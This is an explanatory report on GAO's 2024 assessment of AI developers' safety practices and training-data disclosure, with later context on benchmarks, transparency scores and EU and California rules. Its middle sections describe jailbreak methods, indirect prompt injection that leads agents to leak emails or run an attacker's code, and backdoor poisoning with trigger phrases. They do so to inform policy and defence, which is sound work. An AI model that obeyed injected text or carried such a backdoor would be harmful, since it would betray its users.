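# The US Government Accountability Office's 2024 report on how AI developers test and safeguard generative models

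## The senators' request of 2023 and the eight companies GAO examined

On 22 October 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the nonpartisan agency that audits and investigates for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a 13-page report on how eight companies train, test and release generative AI models. GAO's main finding was that the companies use many of the same safety practices, but their models still make errors and remain vulnerable to attack, and the companies disclose little about the data used to train them. GAO did not check whether the practices work.

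Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. GAO's report covers only text. "Developer" here means a company that builds and releases such models. Training data is the millions to trillions of data points that a developer feeds through a model to improve its performance. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave so that the developer can fix the faults. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limits.

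### What GAO can require of a private company

Congress created GAO in 1921 to investigate the use of federal money, and it still spends much of its time auditing federal accounts and evaluating programmes. Gene Dodaro headed the agency as Comptroller General both when the senators wrote and when the report appeared. His term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has been acting head since then. A Senate committee has advanced President Trump's nominee, Eric Ueland, but at the start of December 2026 Senator Thom Tillis was keeping Ueland out of a vote to confirm a group of nominees together, as Heckman reported in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (2026).

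GAO has strong powers over federal agencies. Its protocols for dealing with them (GAO, 2019) describe a right to drafts, classified material and business-confidential data. If an agency head refuses to hand over a record, the Comptroller General can generally sue for it.

Under the section of the U.S. Code on *Availability of information and inspection of records*, the Comptroller General may subpoena a private party only for records to which GAO already has access, either by law or by that party's agreement. According to GAO's protocols, it can reach some records of contractors that receive federal funds "under certain circumstances". Several of the eight developers do sell to the government, but this access is tied to the federal funds and would be unlikely to extend to how a company trained a commercial model. It seems, then, that GAO could ask the eight for interviews and papers but could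 not make them hand over their test logs or training sets. Apart from what the developers had already published, GAO depended on what they chose to tell it.

The report is a technology assessment, a study that explains a technology and its effects to Congress, rather than an audit of a federal programme. GAO expanded this line of work in 2019, when it created a team for science and technology. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) lists the common aims of such studies as describing a technology, assessing its opportunities and challenges, and assessing policy options. GAO's website also includes policy options, for promoting a technology or regulating its effects, in its description of what an assessment offers. The October 2024 report contains no policy options or recommendations. GAO kept to description, which it says is what Congress had asked for.

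### The letter of June 2023

The senators' request was broader than the 2024 report. On 22 June 2023, Democratic senators Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Gary Peters of Michigan sent Dodaro a letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) requesting "a detailed technology assessment of the potential harms of generative AI" and of ways to mitigate them.

The senators acknowledged that the technology could speed up research and software development, but described harms that had already occurred. Scammers were using it to imitate voices, and people were making pornographic deepfakes without consent, particularly of women. An eating-disorder helpline had suspended its chatbot after it gave harmful advice to people in recovery, and a man had taken his own life after exchanges with another chatbot. The senators also raised false and possibly defamatory output, racist and sexist stereotypes, the electricity and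 water that data centres consume, and the low-paid workers who label data and screen disturbing material. For future risks, they cited the possible use of AI in making chemical and biological weapons, and a recent poll in which over a third of the researchers who replied thought AI might cause a disaster on the scale of nuclear war. They then asked thirteen questions, on subjects ranging from the disclosure of training data to human extinction.

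The request ranked high under GAO's protocols for dealing with Congress, which put requests from committee leaders above those from individual members. Peters chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, one of the two committees that oversee GAO itself. GAO also considers whether the subject of a request receives federal funds or falls under federal law, and commercial chatbots do not clearly do either. GAO nevertheless accepted within days. According to FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*, A. Nicole Clowers, who managed the agency's relations with Congress, wrote back at the end of June that the work was within GAO's authority and that qualified staff would be available soon. A spokesman told FedScoop that GAO would decide on its approach and timetable once the work had begun.

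GAO decided to produce a series of reports. The first, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 20 June 2024, almost exactly a year after the letter. In this primer, GAO explained how the main kinds of model work, what made them commercially possible, and where industries might use them. GAO reported, for example, that training one large model can occupy tens of thousands of processors for months and cost several hundred million dollars. The October report was the second, and GAO planned others on the effects of generative AI on society and the environment, and on the federal government's own research and use.

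In June GAO announced that a future report would assess "best practices" for developing and deploying generative AI, but in October it described "common practices". The change in wording matters for how to read the second instalment, because a practice can be common without being good.

### Why these eight developers

GAO selected the same eight companies for both reports: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. All had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 to manage the risks of AI. GAO also considered what it knew of the generative AI each company had created, according to the summary page for its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

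The Biden administration secured the eight commitments from leading AI companies. The companies agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who found flaws, develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Finally, they agreed to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. They faced no penalty for failing to meet the commitments, and the White House set up no system to monitor them.

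Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, and eight more signed in September. GAO left out Inflection from the July group and Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI from the September group, and did not give a reason for each omission. Apple did not sign until July 2024, when GAO was already working on the second report.

Ten months after that report, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met each one. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.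 Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red teaming across all the risk areas named in the commitments.

A company could score low in this study without having broken a promise, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no sufficient public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. The wording of the pledges also made scoring difficult. Two scorers working independently agreed on 75.6% of their initial judgements, and the whole team settled the rest. The scores best measure how much each company lets outsiders see, which GAO also depended on.

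The eight companies GAO examined include the six highest scorers on that measure. They average about 67%, against roughly 40% for the eight signatories it did not examine. GAO chose the companies before anyone had published these scores, so this was almost certainly not deliberate, but the practices it called common are those of unusually forthcoming firms.

| Developer | Models listed by GAO, as of April 2024 | Signed the commitments | Score in Wang and colleagues |
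|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Titan Text Express, Titan Image Generator | July 2023 | 66.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1, Claude 3 | July 2023 | 80.0% |
| Google | Gemini, PaLM 2, Imagen 2, Lumiere | July 2023 | 76.7% |
| Meta | Llama 3, Code Llama, Emu, Emu Edit, Emu Video | July 2023 | 66.7% |
| Microsoft | Phi 3, Florence | July 2023 | 73.3% |
| Nvidia | None listed | September 2023 | 50.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DALL-E 3, Sora | July 2023 | 83.3% |
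| Stability AI | Stable LM 2, Stable Beluga 1 and 2, Stable Code, Stable Diffusion SDXL 1.0, Stable Video Diffusion | September 2023 | 36.7% |

Nvidia's entry is blank because GAO listed no models for it, which does not mean the company had none. Nvidia is best known for the processors that other developers use to train their models. GAO mentions one unnamed company whose representatives said it worked on data-centre infrastructure, processing hardware and tools for building models, a description that fits Nvidia well.

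### How GAO gathered its evidence

GAO's staff did the work for the second report between June and October 2024, drawing on related work begun in 2023. They interviewed representatives of the eight developers and read the companies' white papers, model cards and guidance documents. They based the account of attacks on models on a publication on adversarial machine learning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They then sent a draft to outside experts and incorporated their technical comments "as appropriate". The report does not name the experts or reproduce their comments.

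All of this is documentary evidence or testimony. GAO also recognises physical evidence in its protocols, which its staff obtain by inspecting or observing something directly, but the October report has none. GAO doesn't describe its staff testing a model or visiting a developer to watch its testers work.

GAO took its list of common practices partly from the developers' own white papers and partly from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023 to promote the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Neither source is a survey of what developers do, since the order sets out what the government wants done and the papers contain what the companies wish to tell the public about themselves. The interviews might have filled that gap, but GAO does not say how many of the eight companies follow each practice, and refers instead to "developers", "some developers"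 or "several".

President Trump revoked the order, one of the two bases for GAO's list, on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration and three months after the report came out. The voluntary commitments remained in place, as Wang and colleagues point out, because nobody had rescinded them. The companies had said they intended to keep to them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

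GAO almost never identifies the company behind a statement. It writes, for example, that "one developer" bans users who break its rules and that "another developer" builds privacy and security principles into its development process. Readers can't tell whether two such statements come from the same company, or hold the company to what it said. It matters a good deal which company made a statement, because the eight companies' public records on the commitments range from 36.7% to 83.3%.

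The more serious limit is that GAO "did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices," as it states before describing any of them. It adds that their efficacy "may not be fully known" and notes that the developers warn users against trusting a model's output blindly. When GAO writes that developers use red teaming to find weaknesses, its evidence is that developers say they do, and it has no figures on how many weaknesses they find or miss. GAO explains why it made no evaluation only for the handling of training data, where the companies did not share the details it needed. It gives no reason for the other practices, though it would have had trouble doing much more because it cannot compel private developers to produce their test results.

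## What the report found about testing, safeguards and attacks

GAO described five practices that developers use to make their models safer and more accurate: benchmark tests, review by multi-disciplinary teams, monitoring after release, red teaming, and privacy and safety policies. GAO did not evaluate the practices, but it reported reservations about several, mostly from outside experts. It also described the limits that developers admit and the main ways to attack a model.

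### Benchmarks and leaked questions

Developers told GAO that they use benchmarks to measure a model's accuracy in areas such as reasoning, factual knowledge, mathematics and languages. Some also publish their models' scores on exams meant for people, such as the SAT and the GRE. A developer may publish its competitors' scores beside its own to highlight where its model does better.

GAO gave five benchmarks as examples. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, suggests that they no longer do much to distinguish the best models. The last column of this table draws on that report.

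| Benchmark | What it tests, according to GAO | Standing in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General reasoning | Leading models match or exceed human performance |
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Leading models are at or near human performance on GPQA Diamond, a subset |
| MATH | Mathematical problem-solving | The survey's mathematics section uses FrontierMath and MathArena |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | As for MATH |
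| HumanEval | Coding in Python | The survey's software section uses SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and Vibe Code Bench |

Once most leading models do very well on a test, their scores bunch together. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer options. By early 2026, MMLU-Pro scores had bunched together too, with the top 15 models all between 87% and 91.2%.

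GAO noted that some researchers say the results are hard to interpret because there are no agreed standards for running these tests. On MMLU, for example, rewording the prompt can shift a model's score by four or five points, according to Stanford HAI, so a one-point lead over a rival may not reflect a real difference.

GAO was also concerned that test questions can leak into the training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of questions it has not seen before, and it takes a test of 100 questions, 20 of which it memorised during training. It gets those 20 right, plus 60% of the other 80, which is 48, and scores 68%. The same leak would raise the score of a model that can answer 90% of unseen questions by only two points, to 92%. Leaks therefore raise the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes the gap between them look smaller. Readers could correct for this only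 if they knew how many questions had leaked, and developers do not disclose their training data in that detail.

In 2025, critics said Meta might have trained its Llama 4 model on benchmark questions and that it had used special variants of the model to climb a public ranking. Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed this.

An expert told GAO that benchmarks can also help measure how harmful a model may be, though GAO's five examples all test ability instead. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few publish results on tests of safety, fairness and similar qualities.

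### Review teams, monitoring, red teaming and policies

Developers said they have a multi-disciplinary team evaluate a model before releasing it. The team may include the model's builders, subject experts, lawyers and specialists in the social effects of technology. They look for unsafe, sexual, graphic or otherwise harmful output, and the company may fix the model or delay its release because of what they find. GAO gives no example of a delayed release. One expert warned that a developer may not put all its models through such a review. GAO lists at least five models each for Meta and Stability AI but does not report which of them a team had examined.

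After release, developers watch for uses that break their rules, and may cut off the users responsible. GAO cautions in general terms that, despite continuous monitoring, models may still be open to attack or produce false or biased output. It does not mention that monitoring works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers. Meta has published the weights of Llama 3, so anyone can run that model without Meta monitoring its use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on AI, points out that people with access to a model's weights can also remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

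Red teaming began in cybersecurity as a simulated attack on an organisation's systems. GAO explains that, for generative models, the term now means something closer to penetration testing, which probes the security of a single system. Developers said they recruit experts in cybersecurity and responsible AI, and in fields such as law, education and healthcare. Several developers test for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for hacking ability, and for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself without human help. Executive Order 14110 named the same areas. Wang and colleagues later found only two companies with public evidence of testing in all the risk areas in the voluntary commitments, so outsiders may be able to confirm such testing at fewer companies than "several" suggests.

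GAO adds in a note to its red-teaming diagram that testers may miss a vulnerability, or that the developer's patch may fail to fix it. Vassilev and colleagues observe that real attackers may also have more time, money or luck than the testers. Someone may also invent a new attack soon after the test. A clean result therefore shows only that those testers did not break the version of the model they tested.

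Privacy and safety policies are a developer's internal rules on which data to use, how to curate it and how to prevent harmful output. One developer told GAO that its policy on curating training data emphasises diversity of gender, race and ethnicity. GAO says only that such measures "may reduce the likelihood" of harmful or discriminatory output. Developers also use these policies to define misuse when they monitor their models, so a company with narrow rules will find few violations.

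### The limits developers admit

Developers acknowledge in their white papers and model cards that, despite precautions, their models may give false answers, show bias or succumb to attacks. False answers are hard to spot because they are worded as confidently as true ones. GAO uses the usual terms for them, "hallucinations" and "confabulations", but gives no figures on how often models produce them or show bias.

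Stanford HAI later reported that hallucination rates on one new accuracy benchmark ranged from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models. Because the rates differ so much, a user can learn very little about any one model from the developers' admission that their models are "not fully reliable."

GAO also warned that a model may be more reliable for some uses than others, and that people may rely on it where it is particularly weak. These weaknesses can be hard to foresee. Stanford HAI reports that, in one test, models handled false statements well when the prompt presented them as another person's beliefs, but much worse when it presented them as the user's own. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

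GAO found that developers may not advertise these limits when they release a new version, and may stress its capabilities and improvements instead. GAO doesn't cite any particular announcement. If GAO is right, the warnings are mostly in technical documents that ordinary users are unlikely to open, even though developers expect users to judge for themselves whether to accept an answer.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

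GAO defines prompt injection as a user entering text that may change a model's behaviour, which can let the user do things the developer did not intend or authorise. Attackers can use it to steal sensitive data, run misinformation campaigns or spread malware. GAO uses the term "jailbreak" for a prompt injection meant to get past a model's safety and moderation safeguards. Experts said attackers need no programming knowledge, only the ability to word a prompt.

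GAO's definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking are hard to distinguish. Its example of prompt injection is a dangerous request reworded as a request for a story, and its example of a jailbreak is an instruction to play a character who has no rules. Both are attempts to get past safeguards, so both are jailbreaks by GAO's definition.

The overlap comes from GAO's source, NIST (2024), the earlier edition of the taxonomy, which treated a jailbreak as a form of direct prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison called this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog post named after the taxonomy. In NIST's revised scheme, Vassilev and colleagues place jailbreaks in a wider class of "direct prompting attacks" and define direct prompt injection more narrowly, as a user adding instructions to more trusted ones, such as those from an application's designer.

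Developers told GAO that they defend against both kinds of attack mainly through red teaming and monitoring. One said it continually red teams its models, blocks abusive prompts and bans the people who send them. Another had published a paper in which a certain prompt injection worked on an older version of its model, but the current version identified it as prohibited. This is evidence that the company protected the model against one known attack, but not that the model would withstand a new one.

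GAO also listed three defences from NIST: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, filtering out instructions in the user's input, and using another model to detect attacks. It omitted NIST's warning that there was "no comprehensive or foolproof solution". That warning still holds. Vassilev and colleagues describe current models as "highly vulnerable" to direct prompt injection. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use on the AILuminate safety benchmark, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it.

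### Instructions hidden in documents and web pages

GAO's account of attacks covers only text that a user types. Its largest omission is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party puts instructions in a web page, email or document that the model later reads while working for somebody else. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, so it may act on a sentence it was only supposed to summarise. The victim is often the user. Researchers have shown that such attacks can make a model give false summaries, hide sources, or forward private emails to the attacker.

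GAO could have included indirect prompt injection. NIST had devoted a whole section to it in the edition that GAO used, and the text description of GAO's diagram uses the term "direct prompt injection", though GAO never says what the other kind is. The three defences GAO lists are the first three on NIST's list for indirect attacks, in the same order. NIST's second defence was to filter instructions out of the material a model retrieves. GAO describes this as filtering the user's input, which would not stop an instruction hidden in a web page. Banning abusive users would not help either, because in an indirect attack the user has done nothing wrong.

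The omission matters more now that developers sell models as agents, systems that prompt a model repeatedly and let it use tools such as a web browser. According to Stanford HAI, agents' accuracy on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. A hidden instruction may lead a chatbot to give a bad answer, but it could lead an agent to run the attacker's code or send out private files. Vassilev and colleagues devoted a separate section to agents in 2025 and noted that research on their security was still at an early stage. Since no current defence stops every attack, they suggest that designers assume some will succeed and limit the damage, for example by dividing work between models with different permissions.

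### Data poisoning

GAO defines data poisoning as manipulating a system's training data or training process to change how it behaves. This happens earlier than prompt attacks, which target a finished model. In a targeted attack, the attacker corrupts a chosen part of the data, typically so that the model fails on particular questions but otherwise works normally. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern such as an unusual phrase, and the trained model misbehaves only when that pattern appears in a request. In a data injection attack, the attacker adds new material to the training set. GAO's example is a chatbot that learned from people on social media and soon became offensive. GAO does not name the chatbot, but the description fits Microsoft's Tay from 2016.

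Models trained on text from the open web are especially exposed to tampering with their training data. Publishers of large datasets often supply a list of web addresses rather than the pages themselves, and each developer downloads the pages later. If some of the domains have expired by then, an attacker can buy one and replace its pages, and developers who then use the list will download the attacker's text.

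GAO says publishers can reduce this risk by including a mechanism for verifying the addresses. This is a mistake, because the address stays the same when a domain changes hands. NIST's remedy is to check the content. The publisher lists each address with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the page, and the downloader computes the code again. If anyone has altered the page, the codes will not match and the downloader can discard the page. NIST cautions that this may not scale well to some of the largest datasets. The check also doesn't protect against a page that was already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash, and it rejects pages whose owners have made harmless edits.

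GAO lists several other defences, including cleaning the data, drawing it from diverse sources, controlling access to it and benchmarking the model's performance. These measures appear under a heading about how commercial developers defend themselves, but GAO does not attribute any of them to a developer. Benchmarking is a poor way to find a backdoor, since the model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger.

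### How many poisoned documents are enough

GAO observed that poisoning is hard to detect because there is so much training data to inspect. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the Alan Turing Institute and universities tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They found that the volume of data gives little protection against poisoning.

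The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, and trained each combination three times. They then compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how improbable a text is, on 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

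The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Under the older assumption, an attacker would have needed a 0.1% share, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model. Souly and colleagues used a more dangerous backdoor for this stage, which made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. It worked on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models on GAO's list. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

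The main experiment used a mild attack on models much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive a commercial model's safety training. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It argues that publishing the results helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker must choose the poisoned text first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards.

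Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, rather than producing enough pages. An attacker can do this by buying an expired domain from a published list. If a few hundred pages are enough for an attack, checking downloads against a hash becomes more worthwhile.

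## What the report found about training data and its disclosure

Developers collect much of their training data from the open web, so attackers can plant poisoned text. GAO reported that developers also license data from third parties and use data from their own users. It learned little about the data used to train any particular model, because the developers it met disclosed no details beyond those in their model cards and similar documents.

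### Where the data comes from

Developers scrape, or automatically copy, web pages, books, computer code, social media posts and online encyclopedias. They generally set a cutoff date for this material, and GAO mentions one popular model with data up to 2023. Many of the pages are still under copyright, even though anyone can read them.

Developers also buy large collections of text that they cannot easily get online, such as long-form writing and conversations. They particularly want conversations that show human emotion across different topics and languages. GAO does not name any sellers or give prices, and the companies rarely do either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 developers and found that only IBM disclosed the sources of its licensed data.

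User data can include prompts, account details, IP addresses, locations and records of how people use a service. Some companies said they use it to improve their products and let users opt out of sharing it. GAO doesn't say whether "improve" means training a model or more modest work, such as fixing a website. People who never look at the settings continue to share their data. Anthropic, by contrast, said in 2025 that it trained its Claude 4 models on data from users who had opted in, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

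GAO also mentions material from human trainers, but it does not mention synthetic data, which AI models produce for training. Anthropic lists synthetic data among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September 2026.

### What the developers kept from GAO

Many of the developers described their training data in broad terms, as information publicly available on the internet. They did not share how they select and clean the data to fit their own privacy and safety policies. They say in their documents that the data is proprietary. GAO concluded that it "cannot evaluate the efficacy of those processes." For example, it could not tell whether one developer's policy of emphasising diversity in its training data affected what went into the model.

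An unnamed expert told GAO that transparency about training data "has worsened over time" and that the descriptions of the data in model cards do not meet guidelines researchers have proposed. GAO reported both claims without testing them.

### What a model card should say

GAO cites *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) for the guidelines. The researchers, most of them at Google, presented their proposal at a conference in January 2019. They wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page card.

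Ideally, a card would describe the training data as fully as the test data, including which datasets the developer used, why it chose them and how it prepared them. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that some data is proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, and in those cases asked for basic details of how the data is distributed over groups of people, plus anything else that would help readers foresee the model's biases. In their sample card for a program that detects toxic comments, they describe the training data as proprietary but disclose that it includes comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, and that crowdworkers labelled the comments.

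Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) covers one of the models on GAO's list. It gives a knowledge cutoff of August 2023 and describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web material, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and contractors, and data generated internally. It does not break the data down by group, language or subject, so it falls short even of the reduced standard for proprietary data, and the expert was right about this card.

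The standard suits systems that classify faces or comments, which Mitchell and colleagues mainly had in mind, better than models trained on trillions of words from the web. Age groups, for example, are much easier to count in a set of portraits than in that much text. But a developer could still report the size of its data or the share in each language.

### Whether disclosure has got worse

The Foundation Model Transparency Index partly tests the expert's claim about the trend. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about a leading foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) compares the first two editions, and Wan and colleagues report the third.

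| Edition | Companies or groups scored | Average score out of 100 | Average scores on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Data 20%, access to data 20% |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Data 34%, access to data 7% |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Data acquisition 31%, data properties 15% |

The second edition came out a month before GAO began work on its report. It suggests that transparency had recently improved, overall and on training data, though outsiders had less access to the data itself. Part of the improvement came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and many companies disclosed information for the first time.

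Most of the companies GAO examined did not share in the improvement on training data. Six of the eight appear in both editions of the index. Of those six, Anthropic's score for data rose by 10 percentage points, Google's fell by 20, and the scores of Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI stayed the same. The average rose partly because of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, and newcomers to the index such as IBM.

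The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. They did find some companies withholding information they had disclosed before. All five of GAO's companies in the new edition lost points overall, from 2 for Amazon to 29 for Meta. The five averaged about 23% on disclosing how they acquire data and 4% on disclosing the data's properties, such as its size and languages, where only Meta scored any points. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, and Stability AI did not reply.

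The expert may have had a longer period in mind. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five training datasets and the weight of each. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of how OpenAI had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. The claim therefore holds for OpenAI over those years. For the companies in GAO's report as a group, the index shows little sign of recovery since 2023.

### Reasons for secrecy

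Companies have some good reasons to disclose little about their training data. If a developer has spent heavily on selecting and cleaning data, publishing the exact mixture would give rivals part of that work. A full list of websites could also help an attacker choose which expired domain to buy and fill with malicious content.

Legal risk may be a bigger reason for companies to keep quiet about their training data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company may be liable if its data contains copyrighted, private or illegal content, such as images of child sexual abuse. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about their data.

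Open Future (2024), a European think tank on digital policy, accepts that developers cannot openly share all their data, but argues that trade secrets should not be a blanket justification for withholding information that others have legitimate reasons to see. Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep an exact recipe secret, but a weak one for withholding the total size of the data or the name of a well-known public dataset. IBM earned every available point on training data in 2025, which shows that a company can disclose far more than the developers in GAO's report do. However, IBM may have less to lose from disclosure because it sells mainly to businesses and isn't competing to build the strongest model.

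Developers keep their training data secret because of the legal risk, but that risk does little to justify the secrecy. Authors can hardly object to a company using their books if they don't know about it.

### Personal information

Training data often includes names, addresses and other personal details. Anthropic states in a privacy notice that it does not set out to collect such details for training, but may collect them incidentally because much of the internet is about people. According to GAO, some models may use personal information to learn how names and addresses fit into sentences, and to learn about public figures in order to answer questions about them.

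Developers can filter their data before training, for example by leaving out sites that collect personal information. An expert told GAO that filtering works better for some details than for others, and that e-mail addresses may be easier to find and remove than identification numbers. GAO doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is the format. E-mail addresses have an @ sign followed by a domain name, so a simple search will find nearly all of them. A nine-digit identification number may look just like an order number or a part number, so a program has to use the surrounding words to tell them apart. Deleting every nine-digit number will damage harmless text, but deleting them more selectively will leave some people's numbers in.

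Developers also test the trained model. One told GAO that it red teams its model for memorised personal information and looks for ways to reduce the risk. A tester might type the beginning of somebody's contact details and check whether the model completes them correctly. Such tests can find only the leaks that testers think to look for, and GAO gives no results from them.

Privacy regulators are still deciding their position on scraping. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, opened a consultation on draft guidelines for scraping in generative AI, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026).

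### What the EU and California now require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content on an official template, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets out. One aim is to help people exercise their copyright and data protection rights, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

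The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For models that were on the market before the duty began, providers generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Those models would include any on GAO's list that the companies offered in the EU.

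Companies were slow to publish summaries of their training data. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found only very brief descriptions from OpenAI and Google for their newest models. A year later, researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found a total of 80 summaries from all providers. They track these in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, where they grade each summary from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. They also list models that they believe should have a summary but for which they could find none.

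| Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | C+ to B | C+ | 0 |
| Amazon | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| Google | C+ | C | 14 |
| Microsoft | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | C | D+ | 0 |
| Stability AI | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The list of missing summaries is preliminary, and some of those models may not need their own. For example, the law may let a provider use the summary for the model on which another is based. The grades are the researchers' judgements, not legal findings. Pleias, a small French developer, received A+ on both measures, so the template does not prevent a good summary.

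Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, shows that a company discloses much more under the law but still leaves a lot out. Anthropic reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, both in the highest band on the form. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its own crawler, ClaudeBot, which collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. It also confirms that it has paid rights holders for licences. The Claude 3 card's description of its data included none of these details.

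The form also asks for the most relevant domain names crawled. Anthropic answers with types of site, such as technical documentation and mathematics sites, and with endings such as .com and .org. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that none of the first 39 summaries the lab found listed the specific websites crawled. Most providers also did not say which version of Common Crawl they used, so a website's owner cannot work out whether a model learned from its pages.

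The template may be part of the problem. It calls for the top 10% of crawled domains without specifying whether to count text and images together or separately, as Bertuzzi (2025) points out in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's requests that month also covered copyright compliance, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

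California passed its own law, AB 2013, a month before GAO's report came out. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind generative AI systems offered to Californians. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data and whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and, unlike the EU's rules, gives developers no extra time to comply for older ones. It does not require a list of websites and sets no penalty of its own.

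### Copyright and fair use

GAO said it was unclear whether training commercial models on copyrighted material infringed copyright. The developers had not disclosed how much copyrighted material they used. Some argued that such training was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. To decide whether a use is fair, courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was taken and the effect on the market for the original.

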